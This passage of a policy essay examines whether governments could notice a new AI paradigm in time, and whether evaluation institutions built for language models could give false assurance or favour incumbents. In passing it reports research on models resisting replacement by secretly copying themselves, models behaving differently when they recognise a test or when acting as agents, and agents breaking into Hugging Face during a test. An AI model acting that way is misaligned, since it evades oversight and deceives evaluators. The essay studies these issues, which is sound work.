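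Governments moved quickly once millions of people were using the technology. They might not get that warning if a new kind of AI needs little compute, because Byrnes expects a dangerous system to exist before a popular product does. Detection was also harder than the record suggests, since a history of the transformer leaves out most of the other ideas that seemed promising at the time.

### Reasoning models and DeepSeek

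Governments did better with reasoning models. In November 2023 Reuters reported that some OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a potentially dangerous discovery called Q*. The Verge quoted someone who said the board had never received such a letter. If the letter existed, it was addressed to the company's own directors, so governments would have learned nothing from it until journalists heard about it. In July 2024 Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Strawberry to improve reasoning.

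OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, ten months after the first news story. The British and American institutes tested o1 before its full release. They did not have to discover the new method themselves because they had a relationship with OpenAI, which invented it.

They had no such relationship with DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released R1, a reasoning model with openly available parameters, on 20 January 2025. But there were plenty of earlier signals. DeepSeek had described a key part of the training method in a paper in February 2024, previewed its reasoning model publicly in November, and published the underlying language model, DeepSeek-V3, in December. Its parent, a hedge fund, had reportedly bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before American export controls began in 2022. Investors were still surprised, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value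 on 27 January.

A compute threshold would not have singled out R1. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. That is a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and the reinforcement learning used to produce R1 probably added fairly little.

R1 appeared just over four months after the o1 preview. The UK institute estimated in the Trends Report that openly available models trailed private ones by four to eight months. If another new method spread as quickly, officials who learned about it from the leading company would have less than a year before it was widely available, and even less time if they first heard of it at release.

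### Byrnes's argument for a sudden arrival

Byrnes thinks the next method will give much less warning than language models did, partly because it will attract little attention at first. Language models can already do so much that a new approach will struggle to attract money or users until it can do something they can't. He expects its early versions to look like toys, useful for small demonstrations or a few dull applications.

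Byrnes also expects a brain-like system to acquire its abilities in a different order from a language model. Language models become useful early because they imitate what people have written, but he thinks they then struggle to go beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, like AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero began with random moves and overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours of training. Byrnes infers that most of the research would go into reaching human-level understanding, and that going beyond it would need little more.

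He therefore estimates that the time between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence would be at most two years and possibly zero, since a single training run, which could take a couple of weeks, might produce the whole improvement. If he is right, the system would probably become dangerous while its developers were still testing it, before they had sold or deployed anything, so governments would see no customers, incident reports or economic effects.

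Byrnes argues that people who expect a gradual change need to name an obstacle that would hold the new system back for years after it became impressive, and he cannot think of one.

AlphaZero supports his argument less than it first appears to. Chess programs as a whole took years to improve from the level of weak human players to that of the best, as the commenter quoted earlier pointed out, and anyone following them could see the progress. AlphaZero also had the exact rules of its game and could play millions of practice games quickly. A system that had to learn biology or politics would get slower and less reliable feedback. Still, if nobody had built a decent chess program before AlphaZero, observers would have had only those four hours to notice the progress.

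### Money, staff and publicity

One likely obstacle, as the same commenter argued, is that early versions would probably need large clusters, and therefore money and engineers. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive through a sudden breakthrough that somebody could have made years before, though he offers a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

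The current ventures are evidence for the critics' view, because anyone who reads the technology press could list them in an afternoon. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have together raised more than $2.1 billion, and their founders explain their methods to journalists because they need investors and recruits. Sutton and Javed have also publicly described what Oak Lab intends to build.

However, large investments do not prove that a new method needs that much money. Investors may be paying for LeCun's and Silver's reputations, or for computing power that a better algorithm would make unnecessary. Keen Technologies, the company that Sutton and Javed left, announced only $20 million in funding in 2022. Many ordinary software start-ups raise that much, so officials could not identify an important laboratory by its funding alone.

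Byrnes agrees that much of the relevant work is public. He thinks the main progress comes from researchers who experiment with small models and post their papers and code online. But he complains that they often present this work as safety research, using words such as "robustness" and "controllability", though he believes most of them are sincere. An official who searched for research that sounded dangerous would miss much of it.

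### Prospects for the three test cases

Officials would have a good chance of noticing another change like the shift to reasoning models. It would probably start at a company they already deal with, and evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The evaluators' contracts could require the company to tell them when a new training method clearly outperforms the old one, even if only in small experiments. At present, an evaluator might work there for months without hearing about such a project.

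In the **large non-language case**, governments already know who the developers are but lack a good way to tell how capable their systems have become. Whittlestone and Clark recognised this problem in robotics, where experiments are expensive and every laboratory's equipment is different. Amazon ran a yearly contest from 2015 to 2017 in which robots picked items and stowed them on shelves, so observers could compare the robots directly. Governments could fund similar contests for agents in simulated factories and laboratories, and keep some tasks secret until the day of the contest.

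Companies with something to hide might stay away from a contest. A government could then use a legal power to request information, if that power covered every developer of broadly capable AI, regardless of whether the system produces text or how much compute was used to train it. The European Commission's power covers only general-purpose models, and the UK institute has none. At first, it would be enough to request a short annual report on what the system can do, how quickly it is improving and how much computing power it uses.

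A new kind of AI that needs little compute would be the hardest to notice. If its inventors publish, governments still have to pick out the important paper from the rest. Suppose researchers propose 2,000 new learning methods a year and one of them matters. A team that spots the important paper 80% of the time and wrongly flags 2% of the others would raise about 40 false alarms a year, and only about one flag in 50 would be right.

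Checking flagged papers is more manageable than it sounds, because a method that needs little computing power to run also needs little to test. A team of five researchers could spend five to six person-weeks on each paper, repeating the experiment and checking whether performance improves unusually fast with more training. At the UK institute's highest salary, the team would cost about £725,000 a year, or roughly 1% of the institute's budget. The researchers would have to work on isolated machines and keep the early runs small. They would also have to be careful about what they published, since Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations could train such a system once the method was known.

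If the inventors keep the method secret, a government would have to rely on informants or notice that expected publications had stopped appearing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. A team that followed particular AI researchers might likewise notice when several of them stopped publishing and joined the same small company. That would justify visiting the company, though it wouldn't prove that the company had developed a new kind of AI.

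Better whistleblower protection would help most and cost little. Legislators could protect anyone at an AI developer of any size who reports in good faith that a system is becoming dangerously capable, even if the developer has broken no law. The report would need to reach people who could assess it within days, because on Byrnes's timetable a training run might last only a couple of weeks.

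## Could institutions built for language models do harm after a shift?

A government that ran an unfamiliar system through tests made for language models might wrongly think it had evidence about that system, while a government with no AI institute would at least know that it had none. Existing institutions could also favour established companies over safer newcomers, or keep money and staff on an old problem. Of these possible harms, false assurance is the best supported by evidence, although nearly all of that evidence comes from language models.

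### False assurance

The argument assumes that a new system gets a good result on a test made for text, that somebody with authority believes the result, and that this person then takes less care than they would have without it.

An agent that cannot read could still appear to pass a safety test designed for language models. Suppose the British start-up attaches an ordinary language model to its plant agent so that operators can type instructions. When testers question the product, the language model refuses to help them make a nerve agent. The product passes, but nobody has tested the part that moves the valves. If the start-up instead submits the agent alone, it scores zero on questions about chemical weapons, which looks like the safest possible result even though the agent couldn't read the questions.

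Something similar already happens with language models. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. In one example, the model reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow and has to say whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would instead have to notice the news in an email, among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and would have tools to act on it.

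Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment in which standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. In other experiments, models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out when working as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary. These experiments compared two uses of the same model. A change of architecture would be a larger difference, so testers would have even less reason to assume that a good result carried over.

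Tests can also miss changes in a model's behaviour when its architecture stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes language models that became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, after researchers trained them to sound warm. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

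Running more tests of the wrong kind would not help. A system that fails one time in 100 has just under a 5% chance (0.99^299) of passing 299 independent tests in a row. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists how many trials are needed to keep the risk of false certification below 5%, ranging from 299 for that failure rate to 299,572 for one failure in 100,000. But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble the situations the system will meet, so 300,000 written questions would provide no evidence about how the plant agent handles a valve.

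The second premise is weaker. Specialists at the UK institute would know that a score of zero means nothing for an agent that cannot read. People who see only the word "passed", such as a minister, an insurer or the manager of a chemical plant, are more likely to be misled, and an auditor's certificate could mislead them in the same way. The third premise depends on what these people would have done without the test. If they would have trusted the company's assurances anyway, the test did little extra harm.

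### Incumbents and newcomers

Officials who lack expertise often get it from the companies they regulate. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology companies then promote their own internal practices as the standard for everyone, knowing that competitors with "different architectures or fewer resources" will struggle to comply. Developers of unusual nuclear reactors had similar trouble with rules written for light-water designs.

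The public would lose most if the start-up's system were also safer. Suppose its agent plans by predicting the results of its actions, and engineers can block any plan that would raise the pressure in a vessel above a set limit. A rival sells a controller built on a language model, which is harder to predict. If the law required proof that a system refuses dangerous written requests, only the rival could supply it.

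Plenty of evidence shows that AI companies seek influence. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) see that influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. The University of Edinburgh's summary of their work, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, mentions former policymakers who joined AI companies, large political donations, and public officials who own shares in regulated companies.

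Companies exert some of this influence openly. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published five principles for AI legislation and warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. His proposals include evaluators inside laboratories, which Anthropic already has. The proposals may be good, but they also show how a company can recommend what it already does. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Companies also do not always get their way. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic.

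It is less clear that incumbents want rules that keep competitors out. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades.

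Today's AI rules are also more likely to miss a newcomer than to burden it. California requires safety frameworks only from large developers, and testing in Britain is voluntary. The argument that these institutions could do harm would be much stronger if a government required approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would. Stanton expects the prospects for AI legislation to change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so companies may soon have new definitions to lobby over.

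### Money and attention

Researchers have put most of their testing effort into text. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) found only four public safety evaluations for audio and none for video. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) cited a count of more than 200 safety evaluations, the vast majority for text. The 2023 review suggests that text attracted more research because text systems spread quickly. This focus would become a problem only if researchers kept it after the main danger had moved elsewhere.

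Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe how once everyone assumes that one technology is the future, competitors concentrate on improving it and stop exploring alternatives, while experts who depend on it resist criticism. AI testers could do the same. If funders reward harder text benchmarks, few people will spend a year building a simulated chemical plant to test other kinds of AI.

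But people would still use language models after a shift, and somebody would have to test them. The argument also depends on budgets staying fixed, but an alarming new system might bring in more money, as ChatGPT did in Britain. Institutions are therefore most likely to stay too focused on language models if the new system attracts little notice before it becomes dangerous.

### Collingridge's dilemma

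David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can control a technology early in its life, but they do not yet know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time these are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Society had come to depend on cars by the time the pollution was obvious.

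Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, thinks the dilemma is real but less of an obstacle than it sounds. Many new technologies cause harm in familiar ways, so regulators can understand the danger without fully understanding the invention. This would help with the plant agent, because engineers already understand the chemical hazards. Parson expects more difficulty with artificial intelligence in general, because the term covers so many abilities and uses.

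AI institutions fall on different sides of the dilemma:

| Institution | Side | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical definitions and thresholds | Early | Lawmakers have to guess which features will matter |
| Management standards | Early, but less exposed | Companies must look for risks that lawmakers have not predicted |
| Access agreements | Early, but less exposed | Testers can get access before anyone knows what they will find |
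| Testing institutes and their staff | Between the two | They produce the missing knowledge and can change subject |
| Incident reports and liability | Late | Most of the knowledge comes after harm, when people may already depend on the system |

After a shift, a government could know little about the new system and also find that the laws, tests and careers built around language models had become hard to change.

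### Early or late?

One response is to wait until a system exists before regulating it. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that early warnings can damage the credibility of later ones. Some campaigners who had stressed the risk of AI-designed pathogens lost credibility when evidence suggested that the models of the time posed limited biological risk. Early rules also impose costs immediately, while their benefits come years later, or never if the danger doesn't appear.

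Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, would regulate the use of AI but not its development. He argues that nobody will truly understand advanced AI until somebody builds it, and that licensing developers would concentrate power in a few companies. Two of his supporting claims have become harder to defend. He cited an estimate of less than a 1% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043, which now looks far too low. He also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful because models do harm only when someone uses them, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Howard could count the test as use, but then rules on use would have to cover developers' internal testing.

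Dickinson objects that lawmakers cannot gather the knowledge they need. After generations of research, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is healthy, and lawmakers who regulate a new technology are turning a much less informed guess into a rule. He prefers general law on matters such as fraud and injury, which courts can apply to any invention. That works for many ordinary harms, but courts usually act after the damage is done, and compensation could not undo a catastrophe.

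The argument for starting early is that capacity takes years to build. METR's access at Anthropic followed a year of earlier work, and Congress took decades to replace its Office of Technology Assessment. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper Howard was answering, argued that uncertainty about the best approach should not delay action. Parson thinks governments may have to control some research before they understand the risks well, using controls they can later tighten, loosen or redirect. He acknowledges that this would give technical officials more power and make democratic accountability harder.

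The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest, and they disagree mainly about binding rules. Howard wants more expertise inside government, and Leicht thinks campaigners should have concentrated on AI institutes, which built knowledge and credibility without provoking much opposition. Leicht concedes that his case for patience is weaker if danger arrives suddenly, as Byrnes expects.

### An illustrative sum

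A simple formula shows how false assurance could change the value of building an institution now. Let *p* be the chance of a shift, *V* the institution's value without one, *s* the share of that value that carries over, *H* the harm from false assurance after a shift, and *C* the cost. The expected net value is:

(1 − *p*)*V* + *p*(*sV* − *H*) − *C*

Suppose *p* = 0.5, *V* = 100, *s* = 0.3 and *C* = 40. With no false assurance, the result is 50 + 15 − 40 = 25. If *H* is 60, it is 50 − 15 − 40 = −5. The numbers are invented, but varying *p* shows how much depends on the chance of a shift:

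| Chance of a shift | Net value if *H* = 0 | Net value if *H* = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 42.5 | 27.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | −5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | −37.5 |

At *p* = 0.5, building the institution is worthwhile if *H* is below 50. Once a shift has happened and the money has been spent, the institution does more harm than good if *H* exceeds *sV*, which is 30. A government could therefore be right to build an institution that it should later close or change.

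The formula leaves out what people learn by building an institution. They learn how to recruit specialists, negotiate access and protect a secret model, and could do it faster the second time. If that experience were worth more than 10 after a shift, half its value would exceed 5 and make the −5 positive. The formula also omits the harm from burdening safer newcomers or neglecting a new problem. It doesn't account for timing either, and an institution that works for ten years before a shift does far more good than one that works for ten months. The government partly controls *H*, since officials can withdraw a misleading test.

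### Remedies and their costs

A **sunset clause** makes a rule expire on a set date unless legislators or officials renew it. This would keep an outdated definition from staying in force just because nobody repealed it. But opponents could end a useful rule by doing nothing, perhaps just before a shift. Staff might also leave as the date approached. The clause would suit a text-specific rule, such as the European Commission's output test, better than an institute or a general power to demand information.

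A **scheduled review** keeps the rule in force while officials reconsider it. If reviews happen every two years and a shift could come at any time, officials would wait one year on average for the next review and then need more time to change the rule. They could shorten the wait by also starting a review whenever evaluators report an important new training method. Each review takes staff time and gives incumbents another chance to lobby. A review can also leave out the provision that needs changing. For example, California's yearly recommendations need not cover the definition that contains the words "data set".

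Both remedies resemble Collingridge's, which was to prefer decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and corrected cheaply. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much of it is worth paying for. He would require only some of the options under development to be easy to correct. An AI institute could do this by reserving a small part of its budget for systems that don't use text. Five per cent of the UK institute's £66 million a year would be £3.3 million.

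Testers could also **state which systems a test is valid for**. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark, describes its first full version as text-only. Its developers built separate trial sets for images, including 774 prompts for models that turn text into pictures. For the plant agent, testers would need to state which version they tested, whether it was still learning, which simulator they used, and how rare a failure their trials could have detected. Each kind of system would then need a new test, and a minister who wants to know whether the product is safe would get a narrower answer.

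The government would then have to decide what to do with a system that has no valid test. Blocking it might keep a safer product off the market, but if the government allowed unrestricted sale, the warning on the test would have protected nobody. It could let the start-up run its agent at one plant, with mechanical safety valves as a backup, while testers built a suitable test. The start-up would lose sales during the delay, and the government might have to pay for the test.
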